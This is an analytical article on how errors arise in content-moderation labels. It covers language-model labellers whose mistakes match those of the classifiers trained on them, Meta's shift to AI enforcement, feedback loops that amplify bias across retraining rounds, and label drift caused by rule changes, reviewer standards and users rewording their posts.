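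This error makes online arguments seem to grow more toxic as they continue. With Haiku's labels, toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points for each level of reply, but with the human labels it falls by 0.12 points. Second-person words such as "you" appear in 23% of non-toxic comments that start a thread and 61% of those at least six replies down. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two-thirds of the false rise, which is strong evidence that the word itself caused much of it. Showing Haiku the comment that each reply answered made the false rise larger.

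The study did not train a moderation model on these labels. A model trained on them would probably flag long exchanges more often, including ones where people are helping one another.

Overall agreement with human raters did not reveal the problem. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When both models flagged as many comments as the human raters did, a version of Haiku that scored comments from 0 to 100 had a kappa of 0.31, and Google's Gemma had 0.26. Yet Gemma correctly showed toxicity falling with reply depth, while Haiku showed it rising. Yue proves that even a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 could report a steep rise or a steep fall, because kappa does not depend on where in a conversation the mistakes occur.

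Repeating the labelling would not have exposed the error either, because Haiku was consistently wrong about the same kind of comment. When it labelled a sample of the comments again, only 2.4% of its flags changed.

### Errors that the labeller and the model share

Suppose a language model labels 1,000 harmless comments that use "you" at least four times, and wrongly marks 510 as violations. A new classifier trained on similar labels flags the same 510. If the platform tests the classifier against the language model's labels, it will find no errors, although 51% of the classifier's decisions are wrong.

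The test can also favour the worse of two classifiers. Another classifier might flag only 100 of these comments, all among the 510. It would make far fewer mistakes, but the test would count 410 of its correct decisions as missed violations.

With two possible verdicts, the labeller and the classifier disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement is therefore

*e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*c*,

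where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are their error rates and *c* is the share of items on which both are wrong. If each is wrong on 10% of items and their mistakes are independent, *c* is 1% and they disagree on 18% of items. If they make exactly the same mistakes, *c* is 10% and they never disagree. High agreement can therefore mean that both are accurate or that both have the same fault.

The same problem affects measurements of prevalence. In March 2026, Meta said that it was using AI to help measure how much violating content people see, and that its next reports would reflect this. In its next enforcement report, Meta credited language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. The decline may be real, but if the models that remove nudity and the models that measure it miss the same images, those images will stay on the platform and be missing from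 the estimate.

The people or models doing the measuring can affect the result. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes increases in the measured prevalence of several types of violation largely to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organised their work. Human judgements are a useful check on a language model only if reviewers make them without seeing its answer. Even then, people and models may share some biases, such as those about dialect.

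### Meta's move from reviewers to AI

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Press reports differ on what the company's 90% target for the end of the year covers. Social Media Today's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) describes it as covering nearly all decisions on posts and ads, while The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) limits it to specific content formats.

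Some Meta employees think the change has gone badly. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarises their comments to the Guardian, published on 25 November. They said the AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and removes posts it should leave up. Some teams had shrunk by half, and employees found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that its tests showed, on average, 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found.

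Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 900 in English and 100 in other languages. If AI cuts the English mistakes by 20% and increases the others by 50%, the total falls 13%, to 870, but users who write in other languages are much worse off. The employees' comments don't establish that this happened, because they contain no error rates, and staff who handle complaints see an unusual number of failures. Separate results for each language and policy would help show whether it did.

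If Meta's figures hold for the decisions it stores, its training labels should improve on average. For example, 1,000 human removals might include 90 wrong ones, similar to the precision Meta reports for Facebook. Finding 10% more violations and making 13% fewer wrong removals would result in 1,001 correct removals and about 78 wrong ones. The share of wrong labels would fall from 9% to about 7%. This calculation assumes that "mistakes" means wrong removals, but Meta's statement does not define the word.

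Meta also doesn't make clear which labels it treated as correct. It doesn't say how many experienced reviewers judge each item in its comparisons, how often they disagree or whether they see the AI's decision first. If Meta also trained the AI on these reviewers' verdicts, the AI might beat ordinary reviewers partly by copying the experienced reviewers' mistakes.

If the test posts come from the existing review queue, a result of "10% more violations" would not measure performance on violations that never reach the queue. A random sample of all posts would include those, but it would have to be very large. At a prevalence of 0.2%, 100,000 random posts contain about 200 violations, and a 10% improvement might amount to fewer than 20 posts.

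Meta says people will keep making the most complex and high-impact decisions, including final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. The automated rejection of Camille Hanson's appeal suggests this may not always happen. Even if it does, the remaining human verdicts will mostly concern difficult cases, so new models will have to learn about routine cases largely from earlier models' decisions.

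A platform could prevent this with far fewer reviewers than it employs for enforcement. Facebook's daily sample of 20,000 accounts came to little more than one for each of the roughly 15,000 reviewers it had in 2023. Meta does not say in its announcements whether it trains or tests its new systems on such a random sample.

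## How errors grow, persist or shrink over repeated retraining

A model trained on an earlier model's decisions inherits some of that model's errors. Over many rounds, errors can grow, settle at a fixed size or disappear, depending on how much of the error each round passes on and how much new error it adds. *Bias amplification* occurs when a model's systematic error about a group or kind of content grows from one round of training to the next.

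### Two languages and one review team

Suppose a platform gets equal numbers of posts in Danish and Finnish, and its reviewers can check 1,000 a week. It divides the reviews between the two languages according to how many violations it has recorded in each. Because it hired Danish speakers first, the records start with 60 violations in Danish and 40 in Finnish. Reviewers choose posts at random within each language and never make a mistake, so any error comes from the feedback loop between reviews and records.

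If 10% of posts in each language are violations, reviewers find 60 violations in the first week's 600 Danish reviews and 40 in the 400 Finnish reviews. The split stays at 60 to 40 every week, and the counts never reflect the fact that both languages have the same violation rate.

Now suppose 11% of Finnish posts and 10% of Danish posts are violations. If the platform allocates reviews using only last week's counts, the ratio of Finnish to Danish reviews grows by a factor of 1.1 each week, because a Finnish review is 1.1 times as likely to find a violation. If it uses the total counts since the start, the older records slow this growth.

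The platform might instead send every review to the language with the most recorded violations. Danish would immediately get all 1,000 reviews, and Finnish would continue to get none even if half of all Finnish posts were violations. The table shows the share of reviews that go to Finnish posts.

| Weeks elapsed | Equal rates | Finnish 11%, last week's counts | Finnish 11%, running totals | All reviews to the leader |
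|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| 1 | 40% | 42% | 41% | 0% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% | 45% | 0% |
| 50 | 40% | 99% | 48% | 0% |

At a violation rate of 11%, Finnish posts contain 52% of the violations. Under the rule that uses last week's counts, the Finnish share passes 52% within six weeks and keeps rising until about 99% of new "violation" labels are on Finnish posts. Under the rule that uses running totals, Finnish posts take about 100 weeks to reach half of the reviews and more than a trillion weeks to reach 90%.

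As long as both languages get some reviews, the platform could avoid the problem by dividing the violations it finds in each language by the number of reviews in that language, which gives about 10% and 11% every week. But a classifier trained with unreviewed posts labelled harmless doesn't make this correction, because its scores also reflect how likely a post was to be reviewed. A platform that assigns reviews in proportion to those scores will behave like the one that uses last week's counts.

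### The urn model of predictive policing

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the same process in software that tells police where to patrol. In its model, an urn holds balls of two colours, one for each area, and each ball represents a recorded crime. Each day an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and visits the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn. In moderation, each draw would choose the language of the next post to review.

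When the two rates are equal, the split stays the same only on average. In any one run, it drifts at first and then settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution set by the starting counts. If the records start with 60 Danish violations and 40 Finnish ones, the Danish share will end between about 50% and 69% in 95% of runs. If they start with only six and four, the range widens to between 30% and 86%, so a small set of early verdicts can lead by chance to a large, lasting imbalance.

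For unequal rates, let *x* be the Danish share of the *N* balls, and let λ<sub>D</sub> and λ<sub>F</sub> be the violation rates. A draw adds a Danish ball with probability *x*λ<sub>D</sub>, which raises the share by (1 − *x*)/(*N* + 1). It adds a Finnish ball with probability (1 − *x*)λ<sub>F</sub>, which lowers the share by *x*/(*N* + 1). The average change is therefore

*x*(1 − *x*)(λ<sub>D</sub> − λ<sub>F</sub>) / (*N* + 1).

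This is zero only when one language has all the balls. Otherwise the share tends to move towards the language with the higher rate. Ensign and colleagues prove that this language's share approaches 100% with probability 1, even when the rates are 10% and 11%, but their result does not give the speed. The change is divided by *N* + 1, so it slows as records accumulate. This is why the running totals in the table barely move.

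Models that discard old data change faster. Ensign and colleagues used an urn model to simulate patrols in Oakland, California, based on estimates of drug crime, with each ball having a 1% chance of removal per round. Patrols proportional to estimated crime would have given the busiest area 56.7% of the total when it was paired with the second-busiest area and 61.0% when it was paired with a randomly chosen one. In both simulations it ended up with practically all of them. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, patrol shares did not settle at the correct values and varied widely between runs, which made them less predictable than the urn model's.

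Crime reports from residents can reduce the problem, because residents don't need a patrol to notice crimes. Ensign and colleagues derive an equation for this case, which also works for the two languages. If user reports reflect the true rates and carry half the weight in the records, Finnish settles at 54% of reviews, close to its 52% share of violations. If reports carry only a tenth of the weight, it settles at 62%. On a real platform, reports also depend on who sees a post and why they report it, so they could replace the loop's error with a different one.

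### When retraining settles on a stable model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general condition under which retraining settles down. They call predictions "performative" when they influence the outcomes that they are meant to predict. Let θ stand for a model's adjustable numbers and *D*(θ) for the data that appear while that model is in use. In *repeated risk minimisation*, each new model is the one with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

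θ<sub>*t*+1</sub> = the θ with the lowest average loss on *D*(θ<sub>*t*</sub>).

A model is *stable* if retraining on its own data returns the same model. Whether the process gets there depends on three quantities:

- ε limits how far the data can move when the model's numbers change by one unit.
- β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A high value means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model.

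If ε < γ/β, every round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. For example, if εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size.

If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose scammers drop a trick whenever the filter looks for it and return to it whenever the filter stops. A filter retrained each week on the previous week's data will look for the trick in the weeks scammers avoid it and miss it in the weeks they use it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that such a cycle is possible by giving an example in which the best prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

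The condition is also hard to verify for a moderation system. Valdrighi and colleagues note that a threshold can break the limit on ε, because a tiny change in a score can flip a decision. The guarantee assumes the model learns from all the data, not only accepted cases.

### Stable does not mean correct

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate stability with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same equations can describe reviewers who see a model's score. Suppose there are two kinds of post, and reviewers who don't see a score correctly mark 70% of the first kind and 30% of the second as violations. When reviewers do see a score, the percentage they mark rises by a quarter of a point for each point the score is above 50%, and falls by the same amount for each point below.

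The first model learns from verdicts made without scores, so it gives the two kinds of post scores of 70% and 30%. Reviewers who see these scores mark 75% and 25% as violations. The next model learns those rates, and reviewers who see its scores mark 76.3% and 23.8%. With further retraining, the rates settle at 76.7% and 23.3%.

At that point the model predicts the new verdicts perfectly on average. It nevertheless overstates the difference between the two kinds by a third, and more retraining will not correct it. If *d* is the original distance from 50% and *r* is the fraction of the score's distance that reviewers pass on to their verdicts, the final distance is

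*d* / (1 − *r*).

With *d* = 20 points and *r* = 0.25, this is 26.7 points. The error therefore grows for a few rounds and then persists.

Choosing the model that performs best after deployment would make matters worse in this example. That model would give scores of 90% and 10%, and reviewers would then mark 80% and 20% as violations. The average squared error would fall from 0.179 to 0.170 because more extreme scores make the verdicts easier to predict.

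*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a later survey of the field, compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model produces give no reason to change it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that a stable model can be the worst one available. In one version of its example, the model's parameter θ can be anything from −1 to 1, each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, and the loss after deployment is −0.25θ². Retraining from θ = 1 gives 0.75, then 0.56, and eventually 0. The loss rises at every step, from −0.25 to its maximum of 0, even though each new model is the best choice for the data it was trained on. The example is artificial, but it shows that convergence alone is not evidence of a good model.

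The lending simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues shows a milder version of the problem. By the end, the parameters of the model trained with their own method were still 0.21 away from those of the stable model that learned from every applicant's outcome. This gap was visible only in the simulation's complete records. To an engineer watching the system, the method would have looked successful because its loss barely changed when a new model was deployed.

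### Mixing human and model labels

Platforms rarely train on human verdicts alone. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) study models trained on a growing data set with labels from both people and earlier models. The first model learns only from human labels. In each later round, the data set gains *m* new items labeled by people and *k* labeled by the current model, and the next model trains on everything collected so far.

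The analysis tracks one kind of bias at a time, such as how often the model calls posts in a dialect toxic, and compares it with the rate in the original human labels. The main assumption is a form of calibration. When the training method is used to train a model on any set of labels for the same kinds of items, the bias of the model's predictions must on average be within δ of the bias in those labels.

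Under that assumption, the bias can never exceed the human level by more than

δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*.

The bound can be derived from the long-run limit. Let *p* be the share of new labels that come from the model, *k*/(*m* + *k*), and let *b* be the model's excess bias. The model passes a fraction *p* of this excess to the training data, and the next model adds at most δ. With the full δ added each time, the excess stops growing when *b* = *pb* + δ, so *b* = δ/(1 − *p*), which equals the bound. The result for reviewers who see scores has the same form.

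If δ is 2 percentage points, the bias can grow by at most 4 points when half of the new labels come from the model, and by at most 10 points when 80% do. At 98% the limit is 100 points, which gives no protection, and with no new human labels there is no limit.

The bound therefore predicts stability when:

- every round includes a substantial share of new human labels;
- δ is small and does not increase as the data set grows;
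- the items come at random from traffic whose make-up does not change.

Training on flagged posts violates the last condition. The bound also measures bias relative to the human labels, so it doesn't account for prejudice that reviewers already have.

Hard yes-or-no decisions can make δ large. Suppose reviewers label 60% of some ambiguous kind of post as violations, and the model can't distinguish those posts from the other 40%. A model that always picks the more likely label will label every post of this kind a violation. If half the new labels for these posts come from the model and the rest from reviewers, 80% will be "violation". If 80% come from the model, 92% will be. A model that labeled a random 60% as violations would keep the original rate, but it would treat identical posts differently.

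### What happened to images and toxic text

Taori and Hashimoto tested the idea on three tasks. In the first, image classification, half the training images showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of images the classifier labelled as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points when models supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when they supplied half. Accuracy also improved because the data set had grown tenfold, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed this small bias.

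The second task was to describe what people in photographs were doing and label their gender. The researchers looked at activities for which 60% to 80% of the human labels were "female". The third task was to complete sentences, many of them toxic, with a small language model. Here the researchers compared sampling, which picks among likely words at random, with beam search, which looks for the most likely text overall. The table gives the results when models supplied 80% of the new data.

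| Measure | Human data | First model | Last model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People labelled female, 16 rounds | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| Toxic completions, sampling, 13 rounds | 23% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Toxic completions, beam search, 13 rounds | 23% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per completion, sampling | | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per completion, beam search | | 2.5 | 5.7 |

Most of the gender bias appeared in the first model, before any feedback. With δ at about 20 points, the bound allowed the figure to reach 100% even when people supplied half of the new labels, and it reached 95%. In activities people mostly associated with men, the error grew in the opposite direction, and the female share fell below 10%.

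Toxicity did not grow in either case. Under beam search it fell further below the human level, which a platform might welcome in a chatbot but not in a model that simulates users to test a filter. The number of quotation marks, a sign of garbled, repetitive text, grew beyond the estimated bound under beam search, probably because the calibration assumption did not hold.

The researchers then trained the beam-search model for five times as long, so that it reproduced the patterns in its training data more closely. The final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, which supports their explanation. But with the longer training, 25% of the five-word sequences in the first model's text were copied from its training data, up from 11%, and the model became far worse at predicting new text.

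These experiments don't transfer directly to moderation, because they use randomly selected new items and hold people's behaviour fixed. They do give a platform two numbers to watch: the share of its training labels that come from models, and the gap between a model's predictions and its training labels for each group.

### Fraud labels that nobody checks

When a bank blocks an account application because a model predicts fraud, the bank never learns whether the applicant was honest, but banks often store the prediction as a "fraud" label anyway. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of this practice over four rounds of retraining in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, using more than 500,000 real applications to a large bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. In each round, they stored every blocked application as fraud, trained a new model and set its threshold to block 5%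 of the applicants who appeared to be honest.

The false-positive rate measured against the stored labels stayed at 5%. Measured against the true labels, which the researchers also had, the rate for older applicants rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last.

A simplified example shows how the bank underestimates its false-positive rate. Suppose 10,000 honest people apply in each round, and the first model blocks 500 of them. The bank records those 500 as fraudsters, so the next model learns to block similar people. Because the bank counts these blocks as correct, its threshold still allows the model to block 5% of the other 9,500. If every model repeats all the earlier mistakes, the true false-positive rates over four rounds are 5%, 9.8%, 14.3% and 18.5%, but the bank records 5% each time.

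The gap between age groups still tended to widen when each group had its own threshold, because the bank would set those thresholds using the same faulty labels. When Pombal and colleagues dropped older training data, the recorded and true rates moved closer together, but the difference between age groups grew.

The labels in this experiment are much worse than those on most platforms. If fraud makes up 1% of applications and the model blocks 5% of honest applicants, at least 83% of the people it blocks are honest. By comparison, Facebook's reviewers found that 5% to 10% of its approximate labels for abusive accounts were wrong. The bank simulation therefore probably overstates how quickly errors would grow in a system with high precision.

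Even so, a smaller leak can matter. On the invented platform with a million posts, the model flags 910 violations and 90 harmless posts. Suppose each new model repeats the earlier mistakes, the platform allows 90 new ones each time, and nobody corrects the labels. The fourth model then flags 360 harmless posts. True precision falls from 91% to 72%, but the platform would calculate it as 93% because it counts the 270 older mistakes as violations. Appeals or random checks of removals would interrupt this process.

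### Loops that reduce bias

Feedback does not always make a system worse. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts loops by which part of the system a decision changes, then simulates each type on a platform that recommends one item to two groups of users. The table adds a moderation example for each type.

| Type of loop | What a decision changes | Example in moderation | Result in the simulation |
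|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | People leave after wrongful removals | One group shrank from 504 to 89 of 1,000 users |
| Individual | People's own attributes | Users change what they want to say | Opinions polarised |
| Feature | What the system knows about people | A review adds to an account's history | An underestimate of one group disappeared |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | Reviewers label only flagged posts | Errors vanished quickly for one group, slowly for the other |
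| Outcome | The outcome that becomes the label | A flag makes removal likelier | Predictions settled about 0.2 from users' true interest |

In the feature loop, the platform begins by underestimating one group's interest in the item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation produces accurate new information about what a user likes, and the bias falls to about zero. The moderation equivalent would be a model that overestimates the risk an account poses because of a crude signal, such as the account's age. If reviewers judge the account's posts correctly, its record improves and the model's risk estimate falls. If reviewers make the same mistake as the model, their decisions reinforce it.

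Only the ML model loop resembles training on flagged posts, and in this simulation it eventually corrected itself. The platform learned only from users to whom it recommended the item, and at first few of them came from the less interested group. But some members of that group had unusually high scores by chance, so the model kept getting a few labels from them and slowly learned the true pattern. In the one-number example by Valdrighi and colleagues, the hidden violations never crossed the threshold, so the model got no labels for them and never recovered.

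Several feedback loops can operate on one platform at once. Wrongful removals might drive away some speakers of a dialect, while those who remain win appeals that correct the training labels. The model's measured error for the dialect could then fall partly because the users most affected by its errors have left. Pagan and colleagues simulate the loops one at a time with invented users, so their results show which effects are possible but not which would dominate.

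### Evidence from systems in use

Most of the evidence for bias amplification comes from proofs and simulations. Even the bank study, which used real applications, simulated the retraining. These methods let researchers compare every decision with the truth, but researchers also choose how people respond and which errors get corrected, and those choices largely determine the result.

Field studies measure real behaviour but usually cover one step. The study of Wikipedia's warning dots showed that a flag changes which edits patrollers revert. To predict the effect over ten rounds, researchers would also need to know how much those changes in reverts alter the next model's scores, and how much the new scores alter later reverts. If half of the error carries over each round and the same amount of new error enters each time, the total levels off at twice its initial size, whereas it keeps growing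 if all of the error carries over.

A loop can also involve several companies. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) examines Google's toxicity-scoring service, Perspective, which AI developers have used both to filter training text and to test the resulting models. Perspective flags too much African American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs. Filtering therefore removes some of this language from the training text, and tests that use the same scores can't detect the loss. The paper calls this amplification. The mechanism is a good reason to expect the error to persist, but showing that it grows would require measurements from successive models.

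Public measurements of that kind are scarce for moderation. Facebook's published results for its abusive-account model include a month of daily random samples, which is long enough to measure the model's performance but not to follow a bias through many generations of retraining. Platforms are well placed to do this privately by keeping each version of a model and running them all on the same random sample of posts, which reviewers had judged without seeing any scores. Rising false-positive rates for one group across versions would be direct evidence of amplification. The judgements need to be the same for every version, because new labels each year would mix changes in the model with changes in how reviewers apply the rules.

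## When the meaning of a label changes

A platform that keeps its enforcement decisions for years ends up with labels that different reviewers applied under several versions of its rules. *Label drift* is a change over time in what the same label means. In a platform's statistics, it can look much like a change in what people post, but the two need different fixes.

### Changes in content, prevalence and rules

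A classifier's precision can fall for any of these reasons:

- **The content changes.** P(*x*) changes, but P(*y\** | *x*) does not. An election brings many more posts about politicians, though each kind of post breaks the rules as often as before.
- **The prevalence changes.** P(*y\**) changes, but P(*x* | *y\**) does not. The police shut down a spam gang, and spam falls from 2% of posts to 0.5%. The remaining spam looks like the old spam.
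- **The rule changes.** P(*y\** | *x*) changes for some posts because the platform rewrites its policy. An advert for cannabis that used to be a violation is now allowed.

In the first two cases the old labels are still correct. After a change in content, the platform mainly needs labels for the new kinds of post. After a change in prevalence, it can correct the model's scores with a formula. Let π be the old prevalence and π′ the new one. The odds that a post is a violation are multiplied by

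[π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

In the spam example this is about 0.25, so a post that used to have a 50% chance of being spam now has a 20% chance. This kind of adjustment doesn't work after a rule change, because some of the labels are wrong.

Labels can also drift while the rule stays the same. If reviewers start to read "threat" more broadly, P(*y* = 1 | *x*) rises although P(*y\** = 1 | *x*) does not.

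### Meta's hateful conduct rules

On 7 January 2025, the day Zuckerberg announced higher thresholds for removal, Meta rewrote its hate speech policy and renamed it Hateful Conduct. The new version lets users call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, which the old one prohibited. Meta also dropped a ban on comparing women to household objects.

If a reviewer removed a post in 2024 for calling gay people mentally ill, the decision was correct then, but a model that learns from it now will flag posts that Meta allows. Because these changes loosened the rules, they made some stored "violation" labels wrong and left the "no violation" labels correct. When a platform tightens a rule, some "no violation" labels become wrong instead, and the platform has few examples of the newly banned posts labelled as violations.

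Outdated labels can affect a model for a long time. Suppose a training set has 10,000 old verdicts, 95% of them "violation", on a kind of post that is now allowed. Reviewers add 500 verdicts a month under the new rule and mark 5% as violations. A model trained on all of these labels would give such posts an average score of 0.95 at first, and the average would take 20 months to fall to 0.5.

The correction is slower if fewer of these posts reach reviewers, which is likely because Meta relies more on user reports. It may never happen if software keeps removing the posts and the platform stores those removals as new labels.

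The platform also can't switch all the old labels to "no violation", because some of the posts broke another rule that still applies, such as a ban on threats. Unless the platform recorded which clause each decision relied on, someone has to reread the posts.

### People widen a category when examples become rare

Reviewers' standards can shift without any change in the rules. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people whether each item in a long series belonged to a category. In the first study, participants judged 1,000 dots that ranged from very purple to very blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. That share then fell in steps for some participants, to 6% from the 351st dot onwards, and stayed at 50% for the others.

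When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purplish dots "blue" after earlier calling them "not blue". The control group's judgements barely changed. The table lists all seven studies, and its participant numbers include the control groups.

| What people looked for | Participants | Share of targets | Category became |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Blue dots | 21 | 50% → 6% | Wider |
| Blue dots, after a warning that they would become rarer | 39 | 50% → 6% | Wider |
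| Blue dots, with some people told or paid to be consistent | 91 | 50% → 6% | Wider |
| Blue dots, with a sudden drop for some people | 37 | 50% → 6% | Wider |
| Blue dots, becoming more common | 22 | 6% → 50% | Narrower |
| Threatening faces | 48 | 50% → 6% | Wider |
| Unethical research proposals | 84 | 33% → 4% | Wider |

Telling people to be consistent did not prevent the change. Adding a $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants reduced the change by about 30% on the study's statistical measure.

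The last study is the closest to moderation because participants read short written proposals and approved or rejected them. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

If reviewers behave the same way, a platform's records will understate how much violations have fallen. Suppose clear violations fall from 300 to 30 in every 1,000 reviewed posts, while the number of borderline posts stays at 200. If reviewers start marking 50% of the borderline posts as violations instead of 30%, recorded violations fall from 360 to 130. With a constant standard, they would have fallen to 90. The newest training labels would also reflect the strictest standard.

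### Whether this happens in review queues

Other research has found the opposite effect. Airport screeners and people who search medical images tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that the direction of the effect can depend on whether people are told if they were right. They had 51 people judge dots, with and without feedback after each answer, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People called more of the ambiguous dots blue when they got no feedback, and fewer when they did.

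The researchers propose that people without feedback notice only that they keep answering "no", and compensate by answering "yes" more often. With feedback, people notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms, and become more cautious.

The widening is weaker in practical tasks. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications on visual search. People were considerably less willing to report a target when targets were rare, especially when they got feedback after every decision. Small studies tended to show larger effects, so the average may be too high. They also review experiments on cancerous blood cells and road hazards, in which removing feedback eliminated the extra caution but did not reliably make people widen the category.

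Moderators rarely get feedback on each decision. *When experience does not promote expertise*, which studies how security staff check identity documents, points out that nobody would need a human screener if the right answer were already known. Moderators do hear about some mistakes through quality checks and successful appeals. Appeals mostly reveal wrongful removals, so this feedback would probably push reviewers towards leaving posts up.

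The evidence therefore gives good reason to expect that reviewers' standards change with the mix of posts they see, but it does not establish in which direction. That mix also depends on the platform's software. If a platform lowers the score at which posts are sent for review, violations become rarer in the queue even if users behave as before. Reviewers might also judge a borderline post differently in a random sample, where almost every post is harmless, than in a queue of flagged posts.

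### Calibration, turnover and labelling tools

Platforms can use *calibration* exercises, in which reviewers judge items with known answers, to keep a team's standards aligned. The choice of items can change the labels reviewers give. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a service where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Participants looked for cancerous white blood cells, which appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels. A third of the images had known answers, and participants received feedback on these. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the feedback images for some participants and 50% for others.

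Participants in the 50% groups missed fewer cancerous cells in the images that needed labels, but raised more false alarms. Changing the mix of training examples on a moderation platform might likewise shift its verdicts within days, even if its rules and traffic stayed the same.

Asking more people does not always reduce errors. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which 10% of the cells were cancerous. Individuals missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and majority votes among seven people missed even more, because a majority vote makes a mistake more frequent when most people make it.

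A better remedy was to ask for a probability instead of a yes or no, and then correct the answers using the images with known answers. If *p* is the stated probability, the corrected value *f* satisfies

ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = α ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + β,

where α and β are chosen to fit the known answers. If both are 1, for example, a rating of 30% becomes 54%. In the groups where 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, combined yes-or-no labels from nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Neural networks trained on those labels missed 24%, so they inherited most of the error. After corrections to both individual and combined ratings, the labels missed only about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of healthy cells.

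Pathologists had established which cells were cancerous, but in moderation the "known" answers are usually senior staff's reading of the policy. If the platform doesn't update these answers after a rule change, reviewers will learn the old rule from its calibration exercises.

Staff turnover can cause drift even if no individual reviewer's standards change. Lyu and colleagues found that people without feedback drew the line between blue and purple in different places, and that feedback brought those lines closer together. If experienced reviewers mark 40% of some borderline kind of post as violations and newcomers mark 60%, replacing half of an experienced team with newcomers raises the rate from 40% to 50%. A platform can detect this by giving both groups the same posts and comparing their decisions.

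Redesigning a review tool can also make new labels differ from old ones. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) collected new labels for one set of tweets using five screen designs. One design offered "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" together, while another asked about hate speech first. The design affected how well models trained on the labels performed.

### Users who change their wording

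People who expect a filter to catch "kill" may write "unalive" instead. The rule and the old labels are still correct, but the training set has few examples of the new wording. This change in content is a response to the classifier, unlike the extra posts during an election.

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of violations that use the old wording and 20% of those that use the new. If a tenth of the people still using the old wording switch each month, recall falls from 80% to 52% after six months and 37% after a year. By then, 72% of all violations use the new wording, but only 39% of the violations the classifier catches do. Retraining on flagged posts would help, though the new wording would be under-represented in the training data.

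The meaning of a text also sometimes changes. If a group adopts an innocent word as code for an insult, old posts labelled harmless are still correctly labelled, but identical new posts may be violations. Unless *x* includes the date and context, P(*y\** | *x*) changes even though the written rule stays the same.

Published results from deployed systems show little about how quickly text classifiers lose accuracy. Facebook checked its abusive-account model for only a month, which was too short to show much, and that model relied more on accounts' connections than on their wording. A model's confidence scores may not reveal a loss of accuracy. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found language models used for moderation tended to be overconfident when content differed from what they had learned.

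A direct test would be to train a classifier on posts up to a certain month and measure its recall on random samples from each later month. Reviewers should label all the samples together, under one version of the rules.

### Keeping old labels usable

The remedies work against different kinds of change.

| Remedy | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Record the policy version and clause | Finding labels affected by a rule change | Does not reveal changes in reviewers' standards |
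| Relabel a fixed reference set | Detecting changes in reviewers or tools | Contains no new wording |
| Drop old labels | Limiting the effect of any outdated label | Loses examples of rare violations |
| Use a model that reads the policy | Applying a new rule without new labels | The model may still follow old rules |

Recording the policy version when the reviewer decides is much easier than reconstructing it later. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes a system that keeps versions of its policies and its instructions to language models, and periodically relabels older content so that results from different periods remain comparable. The system also tests every model update on a set of items with trusted labels, because recall differed between models by ten percentage points or more.

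A fixed reference set applies the same idea to people. Suppose reviewers judge the same 1,000 posts every three months, and the share they mark as violations rises from 20% to 24% without a rule change. The posts are the same, so new content or a change in prevalence can't explain the rise. At 500 posts a day, each round takes one reviewer two days. The platform should hide the posts among ordinary work because reviewers might otherwise recognise them, and because the surrounding posts can affect the standard reviewers apply.

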